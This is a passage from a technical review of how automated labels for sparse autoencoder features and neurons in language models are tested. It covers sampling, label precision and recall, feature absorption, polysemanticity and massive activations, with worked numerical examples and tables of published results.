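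Their example of a label that is too narrow describes a feature that fires on "buffer". The explainer wrote one label using the strongest examples, and it covered things that separate or protect, such as physical barriers, chemical buffers and buffers in data processing. It wrote a less tidy label using examples from across the whole distribution, which also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.74 on detection and the broader one 0.93, so the word fragment "buff" seems to explain the feature better than the idea of protection does. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, criticize current labeling methods for assuming that each neuron encodes a single concept. A label about protection makes the same assumption about a feature.

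Broader sampling can also produce a worse label. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food, often leftovers, and about eating, serving or storing it. This label scored 0.89 on detection. When the explainer saw a random sample instead, the weaker examples obscured this pattern, and it wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That is true of most English text, and the label scored 0.54, barely above chance.

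Paulo and colleagues warn that sampling by decile can produce labels that are too broad in the same way. Random sampling carries much the same risk, since 40 random examples will include about four from each decile. This probably explains why the two methods score so similarly. On average, both are better than using only the strongest examples, but the food feature is an exception.

### Do the weak firings matter?

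Researchers disagree about whether poor recall among weak firings is a serious problem, partly because they disagree about what to count. The table below describes an invented feature that fires 1,000 times, at four evenly spaced strengths. Its label fits all of the strong firings but only a fifth of the weakest.

| Activation | Firings | Firings that fit the label | Total activation | Total activation that fits |
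|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 160 | 800 | 160 |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 600 | 480 |
| 11 | 60 | 60 | 660 | 660 |
| 16 | 40 | 40 | 640 | 640 |
| All | 1,000 | 340 | 2,700 | 1,940 |

The label covers 34% of the firings, so its recall is 0.34, but it covers 72% of the total activation. If the activations are squared before summing, which is closer to how they affect reconstruction error, the share is 94%. An explainer that reads the 40 strongest examples will find that the label fits all of them.

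The sampling method matters as much. A grader who takes equal numbers of firings from each of the four strengths, much as Bricken and colleagues did with their intervals, will find that the label fits 75% of them. A grader who samples by decile will find that it fits about 34%, because eight of the ten deciles consist entirely of firings at strength 1. A label can therefore have a high median across evenly spaced intervals and still fail on most firings.

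Templeton and colleagues are not too worried about low grades for very weak activations, which they don't expect to be especially meaningful. They argue that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most. They also observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error, but they give no figures. Bricken and colleagues make a similar argument about the Arabic feature. When they weighted each firing by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic text. They have good reason to use this weighting in their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. They concede that for larger models the argument rests partly on conjecture.

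For the invented feature, a threshold that removes every activation of 1 eliminates 80% of the firings but less than 4% of the sum of squared activations. Of the 200 firings that remain, 180 fit the label, so label recall rises from 0.34 to 0.90. But the threshold also stops the feature from firing on 160 of the 340 tokens where it had correctly fired on the concept. This lowers label precision, because a reader who expects the feature to fire whenever the concept is present will now be wrong about those tokens.

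A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, takes the opposite view. It estimates by eye from Templeton and colleagues' graph that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is strongly active in less than 10% of its firings, and perhaps in only 1%. By Claude 3 Opus's grades, the median firing is irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares naming the feature after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid". These rough estimates are compatible with Templeton and colleagues' claim that the strong activations are specific, and the table shows both patterns.

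One reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* agrees that activation strength matters and proposes measuring the share of total activation that fits a label, which is the 72% in the table. It also points out that removing small activations still harms the model's predictions, though less than removing large ones. The model may be using the small activations in computations that the label doesn't describe. A concept such as deception might be spread across the weak activations of several features whose labels don't mention it.

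Whether weak activations add up in this way depends on their directions. Suppose 200 features are each active at strength 1, and each has a cosine of 0.1 with a direction that a later layer uses. Together they contribute 200 × 0.1, or 20, along that direction. A single feature pointing exactly along it at strength 10 contributes only 10. But if the signs of the 200 cosines are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1.4. A researcher can't tell from a good average reconstruction which case applies to a particular computation.

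The same reply cites one experiment as evidence against hidden contributions. Templeton and colleagues set their code-error feature to a large negative activation while the model read faulty code, and the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. If other features had weakly carried the same information, the bug might still have affected its prediction. But a large negative activation both removes the feature and pushes the model in the opposite direction, possibly hard enough to outweigh weak contributions from other features, so the experiment is only modest evidence that there were none.

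When a feature is used as an alarm, the number of firings matters more than their share of the reconstruction. The post's author gives the example of shutting a system down when the code-error feature fires too much. A low threshold would cause many false alarms from weak firings on other text, while a high one would miss some real errors. In the comments, the author suggests that people reading features could hide every activation below about half of the feature's maximum, and asks how many tokens would still have an active feature to read. For the invented feature, this rule would leave 100 firings, all fitting the label, and hide the other 240 on which the concept was present.

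## When a label holds, does the feature fire?

EleutherAI's "stop" example comes from a real case. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A label that covered every "stop" got a high simulation score, although the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word. OpenAI's credits for the GPT-2 study list the unit as a neuron and name Leo Gao as its discoverer.

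Gao and colleagues warn that this kind of failure gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become sparser and more specific. A very specific feature stays inactive on a lot of closely related text, and a short label easily covers some of that text. A reader who trusts the label may then conclude that the concept is absent when the feature does not fire.

### Why balanced tests hide the problem

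The more rarely a feature fires, the less a balanced detection test reveals about label precision. Suppose a feature fires on 1 passage in 10,000, and a scorer using its label is right on 90% of firing passages and 95% of silent ones. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%. On a test with 100 passages of each kind, it says yes to 90 firing passages and 5 silent ones, so its precision is 95%. The results for a million passages of ordinary text are very different:

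| | Passages | Scorer says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 100 | 90 |
| Feature is silent | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50,085 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 yes answers are right, a precision of 0.18%.

The scorer could make no more than 90 mistakes on the silent passages if at least half of its yes answers were to be right. That is an error rate of 0.009% instead of 5%. A test with 100 silent passages is too small to confirm a rate that low. A scorer with an error rate of 0.5% would get all 100 right about 61% of the time, but its precision in ordinary text would still be under 2%. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.009%, a researcher would need to test the scorer on about 33,000 silent passages for each feature and find no mistakes.

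The label may be better than this calculation suggests. Some of the scorer's mistakes may be careless misreadings of a good label, and at such low firing rates even a few of these outnumber the passages it flags correctly. If the label is "the word 'stop'", a text search can find every passage that fits it without misreading any, so the remaining false alarms are due to the label. Label precision is therefore easier to measure by starting with passages that fit the label and counting how many make the feature fire.

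Gao and colleagues measured precision, or how often a feature fires when its description applies, using token patterns instead of natural-language labels. They had found precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the scorer. Their method, an improved version of Neuron to Graph, describes a feature as a collection of short token patterns. It starts with a passage on which the feature fires and finds the shortest ending that still activates it. It then replaces tokens in that ending with padding, one position at a time, to find out which ones matter, and turns the others into wildcards. The method builds the patterns from up to 16 random firings and tests their recall on another 16. Searching ordinary text for these patterns takes very little computation, so precision is easy to measure.

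The results varied widely. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. Token patterns would work well for "don't stop", but they can't express most of the ideas people put in labels. A low score may therefore only mean that the feature responds to meaning rather than wording.

### Writing text to fit the label

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the plain-English labels of their 300 GPT-2 neurons on sentences that a language model wrote to fit them. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put each one in a sentence. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the rest. Label precision was the share of sentences that activated the neuron. To measure label recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5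 whether the label covered it.

The precision of 0.64 means that the neurons did not fire on about a third of the sentences written to fit their labels. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. One labeled as responding to four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003. A neuron for reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". These neurons responded to only part of what sound like natural categories.

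The labels did contain real information. Their average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired neurons with labels at random. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. All 300 neurons had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and a correlation within such a narrow range is likely to be weak. Even so, a reader choosing among the best-scoring labels would have gained nothing by preferring those with the highest scores. (In a separate test, Huang and colleagues found little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's output as their labels suggested.)

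Combining neurons with similar labels helped only a little. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of several neurons. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons chosen for their similar labels, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

A small, informal experiment posted on a forum tested sparse features from a middle-to-late layer of Gemma 2 2B in a similar way. ChatGPT divided what each feature was supposed to represent into five parts, as "Einstein" might be divided into German, physics, relativity and so on, and wrote three sentences for each part. About 35% of the features fired across all five parts. Others fired on only part of what their label described. One feature labeled as responding to Danish history and politics fired mostly on text about war, especially the German occupation during the Second World War.

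About a third of the features didn't fire on any of the sentences. The real problem is probably smaller, because ChatGPT sometimes described a character instead of using it. A sentence that describes curly braces but doesn't contain them won't activate a feature that responds to the braces themselves. Other cases are harder to explain this way. For example, a feature labeled as responding to statistical terms in research studies didn't fire on regressions, correlations or p-values.

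"Danish history and politics" is the wrong label for a feature about wartime occupation, and a better label would remove the error. Rewording the label can't help when the feature itself is unreliable, as in the earlier example about harmful requests.

### Measuring sensitivity without a label

The sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues separates these two cases because it doesn't use a label. For each feature, they collected 15 short activating passages from 2 million tokens. Ten contained its strongest activations, and the other five were sampled with a bias toward stronger ones. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and asked it to write ten new ones that shared what the examples had in common and varied in the same ways.

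A feature that fires on seven of the ten new passages has an estimated sensitivity of 0.7. In preliminary tests, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically written label along with the examples. The new passages activated the feature less often than when the model had only the examples, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise.

For their main test, Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary is part of Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for the Gemma 2 models. Only 2,061 features passed two filters. Each feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 examples, and at least 90% of its examples had to still activate it when trimmed to ten tokens on either side of the firing. Without the second filter, a feature that needs a long context might seem insensitive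 only because the new passages were too short.

Most of the remaining features did well, but a high label score did not guarantee high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24. Some features had low label scores but high sensitivity. Tian and colleagues attribute these cases mainly to noise in the label test, because the features looked easy to interpret when they read the examples.

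Tian and colleagues used human raters to check whether GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the examples and written the wrong kind of passage. Each rater saw several activating examples and one further passage, without knowing where the passage came from, and judged how well it matched the examples. The raters called 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, and judged only one unrelated. They gave the "indistinguishable" rating to 83% of passages that did activate their feature.

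This is good evidence that most of the failures came from the features themselves, though a few may have come from the test. Eight features with high label scores had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the generated passages began with the words that should have activated the feature. Features failed somewhat more often when little text came before those words.

The 82 insensitive features are about 6% of those with high label scores, but this percentage doesn't apply to the whole dictionary. The filters removed nearly 80% of the sample, including rare features and ones that depend on longer contexts. These may well be harder to activate reliably. The test also ignores activation strength, so a feature counts as sensitive even if it fires only weakly on every new passage.

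Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. In Gemma Scope, the average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so features in the larger dictionaries missed about twice as many of the new passages. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fired. It also appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs, including the Matryoshka autoencoder, which is meant to avoid problems with growing dictionaries. Among dictionaries of the same size, those with fewer features firing per token had lower sensitivity.

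Researchers usually build larger dictionaries to reconstruct activations more accurately and to find more specific features. But the results suggest that larger dictionaries also have more unexplained cases where a feature's label holds and the feature doesn't fire.

### Feature absorption

One reason features fail to fire when their labels hold is well understood. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how autoencoders represent the first letter of a word, a subject they chose because the correct answer is always known. To check whether the model had this information, they also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that recognize each letter from the model's activation vectors.

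In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most words that start with S, but it does not fire on "short", even though a probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Another feature, 1085, fires on variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT". Anyone reading the labels would assume that feature 1085 represents the word and that information about its first letter is missing.

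The information that "short" starts with S is in feature 1085. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as feature 6510 does on other words, so it adds about the same amount along the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by asking the model for the first letter of "short" while setting individual features to zero. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than doing the same to any other feature. When they removed the S component from feature 1085's direction and repeated the test, the feature no longer had a significant effect. They call this phenomenon "feature absorption" because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

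Absorption happens because it lowers the autoencoder's training penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular unit vectors p and q. The activation vector for "sand" is p, and the vector for "short" is p + q, because "short" also starts with S. An autoencoder with two features can represent both words perfectly in two ways. It can keep the concepts separate, with feature 1 along p and feature 2 along q, or it can leave feature 1 along p and point feature 2 along p + q, so that feature 2 alone represents "short".

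| | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
|---|---|---|
| "sand" | Feature 1 at 1 | Feature 1 at 1 |
| "short" | Feature 1 at 1, feature 2 at 1 | Feature 2 at 1.41 |
| Sum of activations | 3 | 2.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The activation of 1.41, or √2, is the length of p + q. Training penalizes the sum of the activations, so it favors the absorbed version, which reconstructs both words just as well. Absorption also happens in autoencoders that limit the number of active features per token instead of penalizing the sum of the activations. Using one feature for "short" instead of two lets another feature be active, which improves the reconstruction elsewhere.

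Feature 1 also has to turn off for "short". Its encoder can do this by subtracting the amount of q in the vector from the amount of p, which gives 1 for "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The decoder direction of feature 1 is still exactly p, so someone who inspected only the direction would find a perfect representation of "starts with S".

The arrangement works only because "short" always starts with S. If the specific concept could occur without the general one, feature 2 would sometimes add p wrongly, and the reconstruction would get worse. Concepts often form such hierarchies. For example, algebra is always mathematics, and a dog is always an animal.

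Chanin and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data with four known directions, one for each concept. One concept was present in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered all four directions perfectly. They then changed the data so that one of the rarer concepts occurred only with the common one. The feature for the common concept stopped firing whenever that rarer concept was present, while the features for the two concepts that remained independent were unaffected.

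In this toy case, the common concept is present in 25% of samples and its feature fires in 20%. A label naming the concept would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.80.

To measure absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the correct letter's features fired. For each word, they found the feature whose removal would most reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. They counted the word as a case of absorption if that feature pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction and had a clearly larger effect than any other. The absorption rate is the fraction of all correctly classified words that were counted this way.

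They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma 2 2B and a few that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active per token. Tian and colleagues found low sensitivity in the same two kinds of dictionary, which is consistent with absorption causing some of it, but they did not measure how much.

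The measured absorption rate is probably too low, because the metric misses cases where several features share the absorbed information or the general feature still fires weakly. The metric also can't detect absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a feature at the original word has little effect.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Each has a simple, accurate label, and a reader who knows about both can combine them. An absorbed feature, however, needs a label such as "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words", and the list of exceptions may be long and seem arbitrary.

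### Less absorption, but the same label score

If label scores measured how reliably features fire, they should improve when absorption decreases. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *C²R*. They train an autoencoder with a penalty that discourages absorption, and report both the absorption rate and an automated label score.

The usual penalty applies to each token separately, which is why it favors a single feature for "short". C²R uses a whole batch. It pairs each feature with the one most similar in direction. For each feature in the pair, it squares the activations, sums them over the batch and takes the square root, then adds the two results. The penalty is larger when the directions are more similar, and zero when they are at right angles.

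Suppose a batch contains 96 ordinary S-words and four occurrences of "short". With separate features, feature 1 fires at strength 1 on all 100 words, and feature 2 fires at strength 1 on the four occurrences of "short". With absorption, feature 1 fires only on the 96 ordinary words, and feature 2 fires at strength √2 on "short".

| | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty | 100 + 4 = 104 | 96 + 4√2 ≈ 101.7 |
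| C²R sum for the pair | √100 + √4 = 12 | √96 + √8 ≈ 12.6 |

Absorption lowers the usual penalty but raises the C²R sum. The weighting adds to the difference because p and q are at right angles, so the separate features incur no C²R penalty. Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked, so they do not guarantee that it always works.

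They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 100 features active per token. The table gives averages over five training runs. They added C²R to Batch TopK, the standard design. OrtSAE and Matryoshka are other attempts to improve Batch TopK.

| Autoencoder | Absorption rate | Label score |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.930 |
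| Batch TopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.931 |

C²R reduced absorption by about two-thirds without making reconstruction worse. The Matryoshka autoencoder reduced it further but reconstructed somewhat less accurately. Across all four designs, the absorption rate varied by a factor of five, while the label score varied by about 0.001, much less than it varied between training runs.

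The design of the label test helps to explain this. Jin and colleagues used a small detection test, with 15 activating passages for the explainer and 15 new passages for the scorer. The label in their sample prompt is about round and circular shapes. Most of the passages that don't fit it are about unrelated subjects, such as Facebook or a change to a transaction, so the scorer only has to separate round things from everything else.

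Suppose a feature's concept appears in one passage in 1,000, and absorption keeps the feature from firing on a fifth of those passages. A randomly chosen passage then has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of exposing the problem. With ten such passages in the test, the chance that any of them does is about 0.2%, so removing the absorption would almost never change the feature's score. Replacing the scorer with a person wouldn't help, because the person would read the same passages.

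However, the absorption rate covers only features for the 26 first letters, while the label score comes from 128 features that Jin and colleagues sampled from the whole dictionary. Such a sample would rarely include any first-letter features. The label score might therefore have stayed the same because most of the sampled features had little absorption. A direct test would measure absorption and the label score on the same features, using words that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

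The label score also changed in some experiments. On Llama 3 8B, absorption fell from 0.147 to 0.041 and the score rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.944. But when Jin and colleagues added C²R to an ordinary TopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, absorption fell from 0.268 to 0.075 and the label score rose from 0.876 to 0.923. C²R also changes other properties of the features, including how much their directions overlap, so the higher score may have nothing to do with absorption. A score of 0.93 is compatible with an absorption rate of either 19% or 4%, so readers have to measure separately how often a labeled feature fails to fire when its label holds.

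## Which features cannot be given one adequate label?

Showing the explainer better examples or asking it to be more specific can fix some poor labels. For other features, no single short label would let a reader predict well when the feature fires. Some of these features fire too rarely to supply examples, and some depend on something outside the passages the explainer reads. Others fire on several unrelated concepts, or in passages where nobody has found a pattern. Researchers have measured the size of only some of these groups, and every figure depends on a cut-off they chose.

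### Features that the sample misses

The number of features too rare to label depends on the text, the length of each passage and the size of the dictionary. Paulo and colleagues varied all three for Gemma 2 9B, mostly in samples of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Text | Tokens per stretch | Never fired | Fired no more than about 200 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 256 | 15% | 30% |
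| 131,000 | RedPajama | 1,024 | 5% | – |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama | 256 | – | about 10% |

In the second row, a tenth of the features fired only when the model read 1,024 tokens at a time, as it had when the autoencoder was trained. But on the Pile, all but 1% fired in short stretches, so nearly all of these features can fire without a long context given the right text.

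The explainer sees 40 passages in which a feature fires, and the label is tested on another 100, so a feature that fires fewer than 200 times has few to spare and is hard to label. In an average layer, about 39,000 features in the larger dictionary fall below that cutoff, compared with about 1,600 in the smaller one. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary learned more features specific to its training data.

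No comparable figure exists for features that fire often but depend on more text than the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues left these features for later work, and Tian and colleagues filtered them out of their sensitivity test along with rare features, without counting the two groups separately.

Some features depend on position rather than content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found 62 features in a Llama 3.1 dictionary that fire almost exclusively on the marker at the beginning of each text. No words come before the marker, so an explainer has no topic to find. The label "start of a text" would be accurate for all 62 features, so it would not distinguish one from another.

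Paulo and colleagues also found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation but doesn't fire on any simple kind of input. Its label scored only 0.60 on detection.

### Is the feature incoherent, or is the label poor?

A researcher can tell an incoherent feature from a poor label by testing whether a reader can recognize the feature's firings from examples instead of a label. Paulo and Belrose devised two such tests and tried them on autoencoders for four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model.

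In their main test, intruder detection, a reader sees five 32-token passages and has to pick out the intruder, the one in which the feature doesn't fire. The other four passages all come from the same decile of activation strength. Other features do fire in the intruder. Brackets mark the firing tokens in the four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

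Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features, with about 10 to 20 sets of passages for each. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest firings. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on eight features, or one in seven. That last share is the most direct estimate here of how many features have no visible pattern, but it is rough. With only 56 features, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%, and a score based on 15 sets can easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

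Language models can also take the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature had a correlation of 0.84 with human accuracy, though people generally did better. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time, so a low score from a weak model is little evidence about the feature itself.

Agreement with the label-based scores was only moderate:

| Test | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
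|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing, F1 | 0.69 |
| Detection, F1 | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.50 means detection scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in how easily people recognized the features. Fuzzing scores probably agree better with people's results because fuzzing also marks tokens in the passages. If people find the intruder easily but the label scores badly, the problem is probably the label or the scorer. If people do no better than chance, rewriting the label from the same kind of passages is unlikely to help. Longer passages might help, because people can't see long-range patterns in 32 tokens either.

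The last row of the table shows Paulo and Belrose's second test, which uses a small embedding model with 22 million parameters. It checks whether a new firing passage is closer in meaning to other firing passages than to silent ones, and does the same for a new silent passage. This takes much less compute than using a large model, but the embeddings mostly reflect the topic of the whole passage and are unlikely to capture what the brackets mean. Paulo and Belrose suspect the test underestimates how interpretable features are.

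Intruder detection can miss a feature that means one thing when it fires strongly and another when it fires weakly, because the feature fires about equally strongly in all four firing passages. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a version in which the feature fires in all five passages, but one passage comes from a different decile of firing strength. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a passage from the weakest decile among four from the strongest 51% of the time. When the four were weak and the odd one was strong, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The strong passages may be so similar that a weak one stands out, while the weak ones vary so much that a strong, typical example doesn't. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features can't both have a single meaning and be simply on or off.

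### Features that fire on several concepts

A polysemantic feature can do well on intruder detection. Suppose a feature fires equally often on chess and on plumbing, and a perfect reader knows nothing else about it. The four firing passages all share one subject an eighth of the time and split evenly three-eighths of the time. In both cases the intruder is obvious because it is the only passage on its subject. The other half of the time the firing passages split three to one, so two passages look out of place and the reader has to guess between them. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 75%. With three equally common subjects it is still 56%. A high score shows that the firings aren't random, but a single label may still be inadequate.

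*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) offers one explanation for why autoencoders learn such features. It argues that when two concepts often occur together, an autoencoder with limited capacity reduces its reconstruction error by representing them jointly. Suppose legal English and Latin phrases have perpendicular directions of length one. Of 100 tokens, 80 involve both, 10 involve only legal English and 10 involve only Latin. The autoencoder has one feature available for the pair.

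If the feature points along legal English, it misses the Latin component on 90 tokens, for a total squared error of 90. If it points halfway between the two directions, it reconstructs the 80 joint tokens exactly and loses half the squared length on each of the other 20, for a total error of 10, so training favors the halfway direction. The feature then fires at 1.41 when both concepts are present and at 0.71 when only one is, so an explainer reading the strongest examples will see only legal Latin. The label "Latin phrases in legal documents" would have a recall of 0.80, because it would miss the firings on legal text without Latin and on Latin outside legal documents.

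Testing a label on random text can also miss a feature's second concept. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A label that mentions only Socrates will probably get a perfect score on a small random sample, because the sample is unlikely to mention either one.

The obvious remedy is to give such a feature more than one description. PRISM, the method that Kopf and colleagues developed, works in three steps:

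1. It collects 1,000 excerpts, each up to 512 tokens long, from the top 1% by average activation.
2. It converts the excerpts into vectors that represent their meaning and sorts them into five clusters.
3. It gives Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster and asks for a description of what they share.

The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions, so a low score suggests that the feature responds to several different things. For example, PRISM's descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles, although OpenAI had marked the neuron as possibly having a single meaning.

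Kopf and colleagues tested 60 neurons or sparse features in each of four models (59 in one comparison). They had Gemini write ten texts to fit each description, then measured how often these texts activated the neuron or feature more strongly than ordinary texts did. The table gives this as an AUROC, where chance is normally 0.50.

| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of five descriptions | Earlier method with one label |
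|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small sparse features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope sparse features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column overstates the benefit because it compares the best of five descriptions with a single label. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, while the average was 0.52. The correct descriptions do contain real information, since their best score was 0.85, but the average correct description did no better than the single label from OpenAI's original method.

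For sparse features, the extra descriptions brought no clear gain. The test may be unfair to these features, which are inactive on most text. Kopf and colleagues' formula, as written, counts a tie as a failure, including when a feature stays at zero on both texts. The usual AUROC would count a tie as half a success. This difference could explain how an average fell below 0.50, and it weakens their conclusion that neurons are easier to interpret than sparse features.

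PRISM does not show how many features need more than one description. It always makes five clusters, even for a feature that responds only to units of time, and Kopf and colleagues set no similarity threshold below which a feature counts as polysemantic. Descriptions of the same feature were more alike for Gemma Scope than for the other three groups, which suggests that Gemma Scope features mix fewer concepts than the neurons do. A human check agreed well with the polysemanticity score, but it involved only six units and one annotator, a co-author.

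*SAGE* (2025) uses an AI agent instead of a fixed number of clusters. The agent proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them against the sparse autoencoder and revises them over several rounds. This suits features with several distinct patterns, because the agent can check whether each proposed pattern makes the feature fire. A count of polysemantic features would also need a rule for when to stop adding descriptions, such as when another one would cover no more of the feature's firings on new text.

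### The features whose removal does the most damage

An average over a whole dictionary counts a feature that hardly matters as much as one that affects almost everything the model does. Researchers often look first at the features whose removal most harms the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan tested whether these features' labels are better or worse than other features' labels.

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector, often at particular positions in the text. Because of these values, between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers studied lies along a single direction. An autoencoder has to reconstruct that direction accurately, and many autoencoder designs can do so in countless ways.

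Suppose the dominant part of an activation vector is (80, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) can reconstruct it at strength 80. Two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can reconstruct it equally well, each at strength 50, because their second components cancel. If a researcher removes the second feature, the reconstruction becomes (40, 30), which loses half of the dominant part and adds an error of 30 in the second component. The removal may do great damage even though neither feature stands for a concept.

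Delisle and Tan found groups of 38 to 106 features that shared the dominant direction, about 1% of the active features in each dictionary. Retraining the autoencoder from a different starting point produced a different group. In the five most affected models, about 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

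The labeling test used the 100 most damaging features and 100 random active ones from one dictionary for each of eight models. An explainer model labeled each feature from up to 30 examples on which it fired, sometimes weakly. A scorer model then used the label to try to distinguish up to 50 new firing examples from 50 on which the feature did not fire. In a harder version, the non-firing examples were passages on which another feature with a similar direction fired. Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B each served as explainer while the other scored, and the table averages the AUROC from both arrangements.

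| Model | Most damaging, random silent text | Random features, random silent text | Most damaging, harder silent text | Random features, harder silent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
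| Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

In seven of the eight models, the most damaging features had worse labels than randomly chosen features on both versions of the test. The difference was large in the first five models, where several scores were close to chance, and small in the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounted for less of the variation.

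Llama 3.1 8B is the exception, probably because many of its most damaging features fire only on the marker at the start of a text. The test examples contain the firing token and up to 32 tokens before it, so for these features they contain little besides that marker. These features are easy to describe and recognize, even against the harder silent examples.

The result depends partly on which model writes the explanations and which model scores them. With Qwen explaining and Mistral scoring, GPT-2's most damaging features scored 0.47 on random silent text. With the roles reversed, the same features scored 0.67, compared with 0.71 for random features. Some of these features therefore have more of a pattern than one would infer from the 0.47 score.

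Delisle and Tan also trained new autoencoders after removing the dominant direction from the activations. In the five most affected models, the 100 most damaging features of the new autoencoders scored between 0.71 and 0.75 on random silent text, close to the scores of random features. Much of the poor labeling therefore came from how the original autoencoders had divided up that direction. The gain was less consistent on the harder test, where GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B did not improve with Mistral as the explainer.

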